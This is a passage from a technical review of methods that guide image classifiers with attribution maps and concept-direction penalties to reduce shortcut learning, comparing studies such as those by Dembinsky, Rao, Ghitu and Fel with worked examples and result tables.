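- a colour tint over the whole image, similar to the difference between two hospitals' scanners.

The cue matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set kept the same rate, while in the other, the shifted test set, the cue matched the label only by chance, in 10% of images.

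The experiments used a convolutional network (ResNet18) trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer. They compared the two attribution losses, Invariance and Alignment, with Sufficiency (training on the object alone) and Uncertainty (training for equal probabilities when the object is hidden). Each objective was run at five values of $\lambda$ with five random seeds per value, and the unguided baseline was run with ten seeds. The results below are for ResNet18, but the transformer results led to the same broad conclusions.

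The attribution losses changed the attribution maps much more than they improved the predictions. They raised importance mass, the share of absolute attribution that falls on the object, by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the shifted test set by at most 1.6 points on average. The sufficiency objective raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in importance mass. It helped most clearly with the square and with strongly predictive backgrounds, and less with the tint, which remains on the object after the background is removed. The uncertainty objective rarely helped, and the benefits of the four objectives did not reliably add up when all were combined.

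Even the 1.6 points may be an overestimate. For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues report the $\lambda$ with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, and the best of several noisy results tends to overstate true performance. Developers would often have no such test set for choosing $\lambda$. It is also unclear whether a stronger penalty would have done more, since small values of $\lambda$ already changed the maps and larger ones had little further effect.

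The improvement in the maps also depended on the method used to compute them. It carried over well from plain gradients to integrated gradients and to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, SHAP and LIME, which hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

### Foreground preference

To measure reliance directly, Dembinsky and colleagues tested the models on two kinds of stripped-down image. Object-only images show the clothing on a plain background of the dataset's average colour. Shortcut-only images show just the square, the background scene or the tint. Foreground preference is the difference in accuracy:

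$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}.$$

The cue always matches the label in the shortcut-only images, so a model that always follows it scores 100% on them, while one that ignores it scores about 10%. A model with 70% accuracy on the object and 40% on the shortcut has a preference of +30 points. So does a model with 45% and 15%, which relies less on the shortcut but is much worse at recognising clothes. Both accuracies therefore need to be reported alongside the difference.

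The unguided ResNet18 did better on the square alone than on the clothing alone, even when the square had matched only half the training labels. Backgrounds and tints dominated only when they were highly predictive. Sufficiency shifted the model towards the object most reliably for the square and for strongly predictive backgrounds. The attribution losses sometimes increased foreground preference too, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

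This comparison somewhat favours Sufficiency, because its extra training images look just like the object-only test images. Some of its improvement on them could come from familiarity with plain backgrounds. Its gains on the shifted test set don't have this problem, since those images have ordinary backgrounds.

### When the map moves further than the behaviour

Dembinsky and colleagues measured the fidelity of the maps by deleting pixels, replacing 5% of the image at a time with the average colour. They did this once starting with the pixels the map ranked highest and once starting with the lowest, and checked after each step whether the predicted class was still the same. The decaying degradation score (DDS) combines the two runs:

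$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \tfrac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3.$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after $i$ steps of deleting the most relevant pixels first, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the same measure with the least relevant pixels deleted first. The weights $w_i$ fall quickly, so the early steps count most. With 20 steps, the tenth counts 17% as much as the first.

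When the square matched 95% of the labels, ResNet18 trained with all four objectives became more accurate on the shifted test set. It also did better on the object alone and worse on the square alone, and its attribution maps moved onto the object. But fidelity, measured by DDS, fell across the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the explanation further towards the object than it moved the model's behaviour.

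For example, let $P$ be 1 when the square is visible and 0 when it isn't, and let $O$ be the same for the object. Suppose the predicted class leads its closest rival by $3P + 0.5O - 1.2$. When both are visible, the lead is 2.3. Deleting the square reduces it to $-0.7$, which changes the prediction, while deleting the object reduces it only to 1.8. A map that highlights the square therefore has high fidelity.

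Now suppose guided training changes the lead to $1.5P + O - 1.2$. The model has improved, since the square's share of the two weights has fallen from 86% to 60%. But deleting the square still changes the prediction (the lead becomes $-0.2$), and deleting the object still doesn't (the lead becomes 0.3). If the new map puts 80% of its attribution on the object, it highlights the part of the image that matters less, which makes it a less accurate explanation than the old map.

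DDS can also fall when the map is entirely accurate, because the score depends on how concentrated the evidence is. Suppose a model uses only the square, and its map ranks the square first. If the square fits within 5% of the image, the prediction changes at the first step when the square goes first and at the last step when it goes last, giving a DDS of 5.5. A model that uses only the clothing might keep its prediction for three steps when the clothing goes first, because half a coat still looks like a coat, and for 17 steps when it goes last. Its DDS is 2.9, although its map is just as accurate and its evidence is much better.

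A drop in DDS from a shortcut-reliant baseline is therefore ambiguous. For example, when backgrounds matched 95% of the labels, Sufficiency improved both accuracy on the shifted test set and foreground preference, but DDS fell for all six explanation methods. DDS may have fallen only because the model's evidence became harder to delete.

### Chest X-rays from different hospitals and angles

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, had already found only a weak link between better saliency maps and better predictions in medical images. But the two were correlated across training runs on a toy task they tried first. The model had to tell one cross from two, and during training the position of a box in one of the bottom corners revealed the answer. They swapped the corners at test time.

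They then built two harder tests from real chest X-rays. In the first, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one collection of scans and 10% from another, and the test set reversed the proportions. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the collections differed visibly. In the second, 90% of the pneumonia cases in the training set came from one camera angle, and the test set again reversed the proportions. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

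The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the most highlighted pixels, divided by the total area they cover. All figures are averages over ten seeds.

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUROC | Overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
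| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Representations of full and masked images matched | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalty on gradient of logit difference | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the pneumonia test, the best classifier had a slightly worse map than the baseline, and the classifier with the best map did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.49. That was still an improvement on the baseline, whose AUROC of 0.20 means it was following the camera angle and so ranking most patients the wrong way round. The rise suggests that the penalty removed much of this reliance without teaching the model to recognise pneumonia.

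Some of the methods reduced performance when the shortcut was absent. With the camera angles balanced, ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.76, while matching the representations reached 0.60 and shuffling the pixels 0.50. Penalizing the logit difference had little effect, with an AUROC of 0.75.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that confounding features inside the masks could explain the weak link. A scanner's contrast or a camera's angle affects the lungs as well as the edges of the picture. A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter learned inside the mask can respond to similar patterns outside it. The map might then highlight the shoulder even though the model learned nothing from shoulders. The samples were small and the shifts were large, so the link could be stronger with other data.

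### Guidance that changed which cue the model followed

Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), found clearer benefits. Their main loss maximises the share of positive attribution that falls inside a box around the object. One of their tests used Waterbirds-100, a dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes. In the training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, but the test set mixes birds and backgrounds. The researchers annotated just 1% of the training images.

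They used a standard network and a B-cos network, whose design makes each pixel's contribution to the output easy to calculate exactly. For the standard network, they multiplied either the pixels or the activations of a late layer by their gradients. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Network | Guidance | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | None | 43.4 | 37.2 | 68.7 |
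| B-cos | Pixels | 56.1 | 40.4 | 71.2 |
| Standard | None | 53.7 | 39.6 | 70.8 |
| Standard | Pixels | 47.9 | 42.4 | 71.2 |
| Standard | Late layer | 60.7 | 56.1 | 78.1 |

Late-layer guidance improved the standard network on both unfamiliar combinations, as expected if the network relied more on the bird. Pixel guidance made the network worse on one and slightly better on the other. This pattern could come from a greater tendency to answer "landbird", and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

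A second experiment shows that the content of the masks mattered. Rao and colleagues also guided the B-cos network towards the background, with land or water as the correct answer. This left the labels of the training images unchanged, so only the masks differed. The network then followed the background on 62.8% of the images of waterbirds on land and the bird on the other 37.2%. With masks that favoured the bird, it followed the bird on 56.1%, a difference that a generic regularising effect can't explain.

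### Penalising gradients in a neighbourhood

To catch steep responses between the training images, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient within a neighbourhood of each image:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\varepsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2.$$

The mask $m$ marks the irrelevant features, and $\xi$ is a change to those features alone. If the gradient over them never exceeds $\delta$ in the neighbourhood, changing them by up to $\varepsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta\varepsilon$. The earlier toy network's step-shaped response to the corners would produce a large penalty if the step lay within that distance.

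Finding the true maximum is impractical, so they approximated it with random changes, an attack or interval bounds, much as Heo and colleagues did for their own objective. As the paper describes them, all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the original image. This measure alone would not penalise a constant slope on the shortcut, so it can't replace a penalty on the size of the gradient.

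The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on the group of test images where it did worst. In the digits dataset, a grey patch reveals the label during training. In the skin-lesion dataset, coloured patches appear only beside harmless lesions. The plant images have a distracting background.

| Training | Digits | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
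| Gradient penalty plus perturbations (Heo and colleagues) | 88.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, random | 88.9 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, attack | 89.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, interval bounds | 94.7 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

Ghitu and colleagues report about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier guidance methods, but this figure is not a comparison with an unguided model. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points for the random version on plants. The interval version's accuracy also fell quickly when they added or removed network layers without retuning.

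Their other experiments suggest that much of the earlier methods' success came from general smoothing. On the digits, removing most of the masks hardly affected those methods if weight decay stayed at its original setting, but changing the weight decay quickly reduced their accuracy. The interval version hardly depended on weight decay and failed only when it had no masks.

The skin-lesion results include a probable case of shrinkage. Ghitu and colleagues calculated how much the input gradient could vary when the image changed slightly. With the ordinary gradient penalty, this range shrank about 250-fold in the masked regions, but also more than 200-fold everywhere else. Average accuracy across the groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. They conclude that the model had learned poorly from every part of the image.

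### Reasons for the disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from the test data. If a shortcut still works at test time, relying on it less does not improve test performance. On ordinary photographs, Rao and colleagues generally found that improving the placement of the maps reduced accuracy somewhat, since an object's surroundings often help to identify it. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) guided four networks with a separate map for each abnormality in a medical image. The precision of the maps rose sharply, from 0.140 to 0.625 in one network, while classification performance changed much less. Without a test in which the shortcuts fail, similar performance could mean that reliance on them changed greatly or not at all.

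The shortcut's location also matters, because a spatial mask can mark a corner square as irrelevant but can't exclude the contrast of the lungs without excluding the lungs themselves.

Masks also differ in what they mark. For the digits and skin lesions, Ghitu and colleagues masked the distracting patches. Dembinsky and colleagues masked everything outside the object, and the square is only a small part of that area. Suppose a map puts 10% of its attribution on the square, 50% on the rest of the background and 40% on the object. Moving 14 points from the rest of the background to the object would lower the penalty and raise importance mass without changing the square's share. This may explain some of the weak results but not all, because most of the gradient maps did move away from the square when it matched 95% of the labels. Precise masks seem to matter in general, since the most damaging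 annotation error that Ghitu and colleagues tried was enlarging the masks until they covered useful features.

The studies also differ in which attribution they guide. A plain gradient at one image is easy to change without changing much else in the model. Losses that use the neighbourhood penalty, late-layer maps or B-cos contributions are probably harder to satisfy superficially, and they produced the clearest behavioural gains among attribution losses. This is only indirect evidence that the choice of attribution matters, because the studies also used different datasets and masks.

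Optimisation may be a problem even with a good target. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) argue that the task loss and the explanation loss can pull the weights in opposite directions. Their method alternates between the two goals. In the second step, it trains an added layer to make the features of the full image resemble those of a copy that shows only the marked region. They trained 30 networks per method on 50 images of triangles pointing up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of other triangles. Accuracy was 71% with labels alone, 60% with a gradient penalty and 83% with their method. The pentagons follow the same rule as the triangles, so this tests, without a saliency map, what the networks learned.

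Attributions can also improve a model's behaviour without appearing in the loss. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use them to find regions whose removal pushes the model towards a wrong class. They fill in those regions and train on the altered image with its original label. A model that recognises swans only by the head would also have to learn the neck and wings. They report gains of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on ImageNet-R, a version with drawings and other artistic renditions.

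It remains unclear whether the best attribution losses can match this kind of training. Ghitu and colleagues did not compare their method with training on the object alone, and Dembinsky and colleagues did not test a neighbourhood penalty.

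## Changes in the geometry of internal representations

A penalty inside the network can sometimes separate a colour tint from the object it covers, which a pixel mask can't do. This works when the tint and the object change a layer's activations in different ways. But training can also lower the penalty by changing how the network represents the tint, without necessarily changing how much the network uses it as a shortcut.

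### Directions, centroids and effective dimension

Suppose a network sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and its final representation has two activations. The first, $z_1$, is about 1 for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. The second, $z_2$, is about 1 for a water background and $-1$ for a land background. The photographs form four groups, with centroids (average representations) at $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$.

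A concept's direction is the way the representation moves when the concept changes and everything else stays the same. Putting a bird on water instead of land moves the representation by $(0,2)$, so the background direction, scaled to length 1, is $v=(0,1)$. Estimating this direction requires photographs in which bird type and background vary separately. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, only two of the centroids can be computed, and the difference between them is $(2,2)$, which combines the change in bird type with the change in background.

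Let the difference between the logits be $s = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2$. The network's reliance on the background is then $w\cdot v = w_2$. When bird and background always match, the weights $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$ all give $s = 2$ for waterbirds and $s = -2$ for landbirds, so the task loss is the same for all three. For a waterbird on land, they give $s = 2$, $0$ and $-2$ respectively.

The covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. With $\tilde\lambda_i$ as each direction's share of the total variance, the effective rank is

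$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i \log \tilde\lambda_i\Big).$$

If the four groups are equally common, both eigenvalues are 1 and the effective rank is 2. If bird and background always match, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the effective rank is 1. If they match in 95% of photographs, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.22. The network is the same in all three cases, so any comparison between a guided model and its matched baseline has to use the same images. Even with the same images, a different effective rank doesn't necessarily mean different behaviour, because networks with identical outputs can store their final representations in different coordinates.

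### Penalising reliance on the background

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this kind of penalty on their own version of Waterbirds. In the 2,066 training images, the background predicts the type of bird perfectly. The test set contains 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The network is DINOv2, an image transformer pretrained without labels, whose final representation has 384 activations. A small network on top of it classifies the bird.

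To find the background direction, they took 64 birds, showed each on water and on land, and averaged the difference between the two representations. This required no labels for the type of bird. Their explanation loss is the average of $\nu(z,v)^2$, where $\nu$ measures how strongly the logit responds to the background direction. The two simplest versions are

$$\nu_{\text{grad}} = \nabla_z s\cdot v, \qquad \nu_{\text{grad}\times\text{input}} = (\nabla_z s\cdot v)\,(z\cdot v).$$

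Another version, Shuffle, replaces the representation's position along $v$ with that of a different image and measures how much the logit changes.

Fel and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, averaged over three seeds. Ordinary training of the whole network reached 51.6%, little better than guessing. With the penalties, accuracy was between 93% and 97.7%, and saliency maps shifted from the background to the bird. However, the baseline lacked the 64 birds shown on both backgrounds, which break the correlation between bird and background in the training images.

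### Unused concepts and removed concepts

The penalties had similar effects on accuracy but different effects on the representation. After training with the plain gradient penalty, the original background direction still separated water from land almost perfectly, so the model still encoded the background even though it no longer used it. With the most accurate penalties, the original direction did little better than chance, and so did a new nonlinear probe, which suggests that the final layer no longer contained information about the background.

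The group centroids show the same contrast. All four moved but stayed apart under the gradient penalty, while the land and water centroids of each type of bird merged under gradient × input.

The form of the penalty explains why. Let the encoder, the part of the network that produces the representation, control how strongly the background appears in it, so that $z_2$ is $e$ on water and $-e$ on land. The two penalties become

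$$w_2^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_2^2\,e^2.$$

The first is zero only if the readout ignores the background ($w_2=0$). The second is also zero if the encoder stops representing it ($e=0$).

With gradient × input, the starting values of $w_2$ and $e$ can determine which of these happens. The task loss and the penalty depend on $w_2$ and $e$ only through their product, so if the two learn at the same rate in small steps, gradient descent keeps $w_2^2-e^2$ constant. Suppose training drives the product to zero. Starting from $w_2=2$ and $e=1$, it ends with $w_2\approx1.7$ and $e=0$, so the background disappears. Starting from $w_2=1$ and $e=2$, it ends with $w_2=0$ and $e\approx1.7$, so the background remains but has no effect. Fel and colleagues found a similar switch in their experiments, where removal became the main outcome once the gradient through the input factor passed a critical size.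 Treating that factor as a constant during differentiation eliminates the pressure to remove the concept.

The plain gradient penalty has a different weakness, a version of the rescaling problem with logits. Halving $w_2$ and doubling $e$ leaves every prediction unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter. DINOv2 normalises its final representation, which limits this rescaling. The gain in worst-group accuracy also shows that the model's behaviour did change.

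Which outcome is better depends on how the model will be used later. If the background can still be read from the final layer, a developer can monitor whether the model starts relying on it again. If it is gone, a new classifier trained on that layer can't learn the shortcut, but nobody can use the layer to identify habitats either.

### When the direction moves

A penalty on one fixed direction does not stop the encoder from representing the same concept along another. Let $b$ be 1 for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and let $g$ be 1 for a water background and $-1$ for a land background. Suppose training changes the first activation from $z_1=b$ to $z_1=b+1.5g$, while the readout weights are $(2,0)$. The penalty along the original direction $(0,1)$ is zero, but the logit difference is now $2b+3g$. For a waterbird on land this is $-1$, so the network classifies it as a landbird.

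The background direction is now $(0.83,\,0.55)$. A squared gradient penalty along it would be 2.8, so recomputing the direction shows the reliance on the background. Readout weights proportional to $(1,-1.5)$ can then remove this reliance, since they cancel the background and leave only $b$.

This happened in the Waterbirds experiments too. When the penalty used a fixed direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the background direction moved steadily away from the penalized one. Without a penalty, it barely moved. Ordinary gradient descent causes this drift because background evidence still lowers the task loss, and the penalty blocks only one path from that evidence to the output.

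Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed the direction from the same paired images, usually every 100 training steps. They show that in a linear model, the new encoding grows at a rate proportional to the correlation between the model's remaining errors and the background. Growth slows as the model fits its labels, but each recomputation removes some of the evidence the model was using, which raises the task loss and starts the growth again. With longer intervals, reliance on the background dropped at each update and then grew back. Recomputing every 50 steps kept up with the regrowth, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

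A simpler solution is to stop the representation from changing. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced a similar gradient penalty and froze every layer up to the one where they had measured the direction. Only the later layers could learn, so the concept's direction stayed the same. However, the frozen layers can't learn better features for the task.

Directions also drift in language models. Fel and colleagues applied a gradient × input penalty to OLMo 3 7B during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. They wanted to keep it from becoming more sycophantic, or more willing to abandon an answer when the user objects. The penalty kept sycophancy close to its earlier level. The AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly trained linear probe still scored perfectly. The concept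 had moved slightly and was still readable, so penalising a concept with gradient × input doesn't always remove it.

### Detecting a concept and finding its direction

The best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one to penalise. Suppose a water background raises $z_2$, while brighter lighting raises $z_1$ and $z_2$ equally. A probe for the background should use $z_2-z_1$, which cancels the lighting, so its direction is proportional to $(-1,1)$. But changing the background moves the representation along $(0,1)$. A network with readout weights $(1,1)$ relies on the background, but its gradient along the probe's direction is zero, so a penalty on that gradient would not discourage this reliance.

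With DINOv2 frozen, Fel and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of about 90% when they penalised the direction of the difference between average representations, and about 80% when they penalised the direction of a logistic-regression probe.

Dreyer and colleagues measured the mismatch by adding artefacts to images, such as a timestamp or extra brightness, and recording how a convolutional network's activations changed. Directions from ordinary linear classifiers had a cosine similarity of less than 0.6 with the average change, while a direction based on the covariance between activations and concept labels had a similarity above 0.9. For yes-or-no labels, this direction is the same as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

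Penalising one direction may also not be enough to stop a model from using a shortcut. In a test with chest X-rays, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a collapsed lung from images in which every patient with the condition had a chest drain and no other patient did. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. They then used a language model to pick out features that looked like drains or other irrelevant cues, and constructed the directions to penalise from these features. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, and some versions matched or exceeded the result with balanced data. One direction may have missed part of the shortcut because drains vary in side, course and position. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

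### Equal averages with different covariances

Fel and colleagues also tried methods that edit the representation without penalising attributions. One of them, LEACE, changes the activations so that their averages for water and land backgrounds are equal, which prevents any linear classifier at that layer from detecting the background. They applied it at the ninth layer while the whole network continued to train. The original direction's AUROC fell to 0.44, and a new linear probe reached only 0.59. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

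The background had moved from the averages into the covariance. For example, put the water images at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the land images at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both groups average $(0,0)$, and no straight line separates them. But the two activations rise and fall together on water and move in opposite directions on land. The quantity

$$|z_1+z_2|-|z_1-z_2|$$

is 2 for every water image and $-2$ for every land image. An absolute value is the sum of two ReLU units, so the next layer can easily turn this pattern back into an ordinary direction.

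The attribution penalties behaved differently at the same layer. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.9% with gradient × input to 93.8% with Shuffle, and the original direction still detected the background with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Gradient × input had merged the land and water centroids at the last layer, so a penalty can remove a concept at one layer but leave it readable at another.

### Damage to features that the task needs

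In the toy example, the bird and background directions are perpendicular, so removing one leaves the other intact. Real concepts often overlap. Suppose the evidence for a disease lies along $(1,0)$ and an artefact lies along $(1,1)$. Removing the component along the artefact's direction turns $(1,0)$ into $(0.5,-0.5)$. A readout that uses only the first activation now gets half the evidence. A retrained readout can recover the full evidence by subtracting the second activation from the first.

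Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured this damage for a correction that involves no retraining. Projective class artefact compensation (P-ClArC) replaces each representation $a$ with

$$a - v\,v^{\top}(a-\bar z),$$

where $v$ is the artefact's direction and $\bar z$ is the average representation of images without it. Every image therefore gets the same position along $v$. On photographs of skin lesions, the artefacts were plasters, pen marks and reflections of light. Correcting for them lowered a ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 83.3% to 61.0%. Pale or white patches of skin strongly activated the reflection direction, so the correction suppressed them as well, although they could matter for the diagnosis.

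Correcting for more artefacts increased the damage. On synthetic images of ten kinds of bird, suppressing ten background objects lowered a ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, which is worse than guessing.

Bareeva and colleagues then applied the correction only when the network predicted a class that the artefact usually accompanies. Accuracy on clean skin images returned to 83.3%. On the synthetic birds it returned to 93.3%, but for some networks this selective correction helped little on images that contained the artefact. It also doesn't separate the overlapping features, so it can still damage useful evidence in the images it changes.

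A penalty during training should do less damage, because the later layers can adapt. Dreyer and colleagues compared their gradient penalty with P-ClArC on skin lesions, using an artificial signal in the lowest bits of the pixel values that is almost invisible to people. During training, the signal appeared in only one class. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean test images and on images that all carried the signal:

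| Network | Test images | Ordinary | P-ClArC | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Clean | 76.2 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| | With signal | 34.9 | 49.0 | 57.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 81.8 | 60.8 | 78.5 |
| | With signal | 56.8 | 59.9 | 71.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 84.2 | 19.7 | 78.7 |
| | With signal | 62.9 | 29.6 | 75.6 |

In all three networks, the penalty gave the best accuracy on images with the signal, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 5.5 points. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the artefact's direction overlaps with features the task needs.

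Their penalty on the internal direction also worked better than pixel masks when the artefact was extra brightness across a whole X-ray. It raised VGG-16's accuracy on brightened images to 77.7%, compared with 49.8% under the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues, with no loss on normal images.

Sometimes the damage affects particular classes. If many of the training photographs of tench, a kind of fish, have a timestamp, a model can use the timestamp as a shortcut for recognising tench. But the features that detect the timestamp also help to recognise digital clocks, so suppressing it for every class lowered accuracy on clocks and similar objects. Penalising only the tench logit avoided this. A developer who checks only average accuracy over a thousand classes could easily miss such a loss.

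### Class selectivity and two kinds of robustness

Earlier experiments had already shown that a penalty on an interpretable property can change a representation's dimension and the model's robustness. Researchers often try to explain a network by finding units that respond to one class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked whether networks need such units. They define a unit's class selectivity as

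$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They added the network's average selectivity to the loss, with a weight that could push it either up or down.

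In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, lowering the units' average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy, to about 25% when training pushed selectivity up most strongly. Networks with units that are easier to label can therefore be worse classifiers.

Most of the reduction in selectivity was real. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether training had instead spread the selectivity over combinations of units, much as the encoder in the Waterbirds experiments moved the background information. They searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity and found that these had also become less selective, except in the last layers, where the change was small.

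In a second paper, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested the same kind of network on altered images. Lowering selectivity raised accuracy under ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur (average-case robustness) from 13.5% to 17.0%, and accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption. But lowering selectivity also reduced accuracy under adversarial attack (worst-case robustness), while raising it made networks harder to attack.

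They measured a layer's dimension as the number of principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, needed to explain 95% of its variance. Networks with lower selectivity had more dimensions in their early layers. Corruptions and attacks also changed the activations along more dimensions in these networks, and attacks increased this number more than corruptions did. A workshop version, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), found the same pattern with a 90% threshold.

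Leavitt and Morcos suggest that spreading class information over many units reduces the effect of random damage but gives an attacker more directions to exploit. The low-selectivity networks also had larger gradients from input to output, which would make them easier to attack regardless of dimension, so the experiments don't show that dimension is the cause. The attacks used only the network's own gradients, and the stronger of the two changed each pixel value by 0.0001 per step. Gradient masking didn't fully explain the selective networks' advantage, but stronger attacks might reduce that advantage.

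A developer who adds a penalty to make individual units easier to interpret should test robustness to both noise and adversarial attacks. A test with noisy images alone would have favoured the networks that were easiest to attack.

### Decorrelating features on purpose

Some training methods deliberately change the geometry of representations to improve explanations. *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour et al., 2026) argues that correlated features make saliency maps noisy. If two activations carry the same information, the network can divide its weight between them in many ways, such as readout weights of $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ or $(0,2)$. The gradient then spreads over redundant features.

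Their method first whitens the representation. With $\mu$ as the average representation and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix, it computes

$$\tilde z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu),$$

which gives every direction a variance of 1 and removes the correlations. To save computation, it does this separately for groups of 64 features. The loss also includes a penalty on any remaining correlation and the consistency term from saliency-guided training, which keeps predictions stable when low-gradient pixels are replaced.

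In the bird example, where 95% of backgrounds match, whitening would raise the effective rank from 1.22 to 2 by shrinking the main direction by a factor of 1.4 and stretching the weaker one by a factor of 3.2. The stretching could be useful here because the images in which bird and background don't match lie along the weaker direction. In another dataset, the weaker direction might contain mostly noise. Whitening also can't determine which of two correlated features is the shortcut.

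On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 94.6% accuracy with ordinary training, 92.8% with saliency-guided training and 95.1% with the full method. Whitening the features alone gave 81.4%, so the benefit depends on the combination. Karkehabadi and colleagues don't report the effective rank before and after training, so their results don't show how much the geometry changed or whether that change caused the improvement.

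They tested the explanations by removing pixels from handwritten digits, starting with those the saliency map ranked highest. Accuracy fell fastest for their method. They take this to mean that their method identifies important pixels better, but the three maps came from three different networks. A network that is more sensitive to missing pixels would also lose accuracy quickly, even if its map were no better.

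### Logit size and rank collapse

Gradient penalties often favour smaller logits, and small logits at the start of training can lead to a representation with far fewer dimensions. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the second effect in *Unpacking Softmax* by raising the softmax temperature during training, which acts like shrinking the logits. They measured the rank of the logits over many images by counting the singular values above a small threshold. This rank is the number of independent directions in which the logits vary appreciably.

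For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, the rank was 947 with ordinary training and 128 when the logits started small. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, it fell from 99 to 59. Because softmax is nonlinear, logits that vary in only a few directions can still produce a distinct set of probabilities for every class.

In the proposed mechanism, the network's predictions start out nearly uniform, so its logits have to grow quickly to lower the task loss. They grow fastest when successive layers align so that each one amplifies what the previous layer amplified most. Over eight layers, a direction that grows by 50% per layer becomes 26 times larger, while one that grows by 10% only doubles. A few directions soon dominate, and the weaker ones have difficulty catching up because the gradient for a layer's weights can't have a higher rank than the activations entering that layer.

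The collapse had mixed effects. Masarczyk and colleagues trained small classifiers on the features from each layer to recognise images from a different dataset. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the final layer's accuracy was 5% below the best layer's after ordinary training and 22% below when the logits started small. But the low-rank networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images. For a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC for detection rose from 0.62 to 0.76.

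Explanation-shaping penalties might lead to rank collapse this way, but nobody has demonstrated it. In these experiments, the logits started small, and their rapid growth caused the collapse. A gradient penalty resists that growth throughout training, so it might prevent the layers from lining up. A penalty that starts at zero and increases later would also miss the early stage when most of the collapse happens.

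Another possible route runs through the arrangement of the class centroids. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define a network's geometric complexity as the average squared input gradient of its logits:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2.$$
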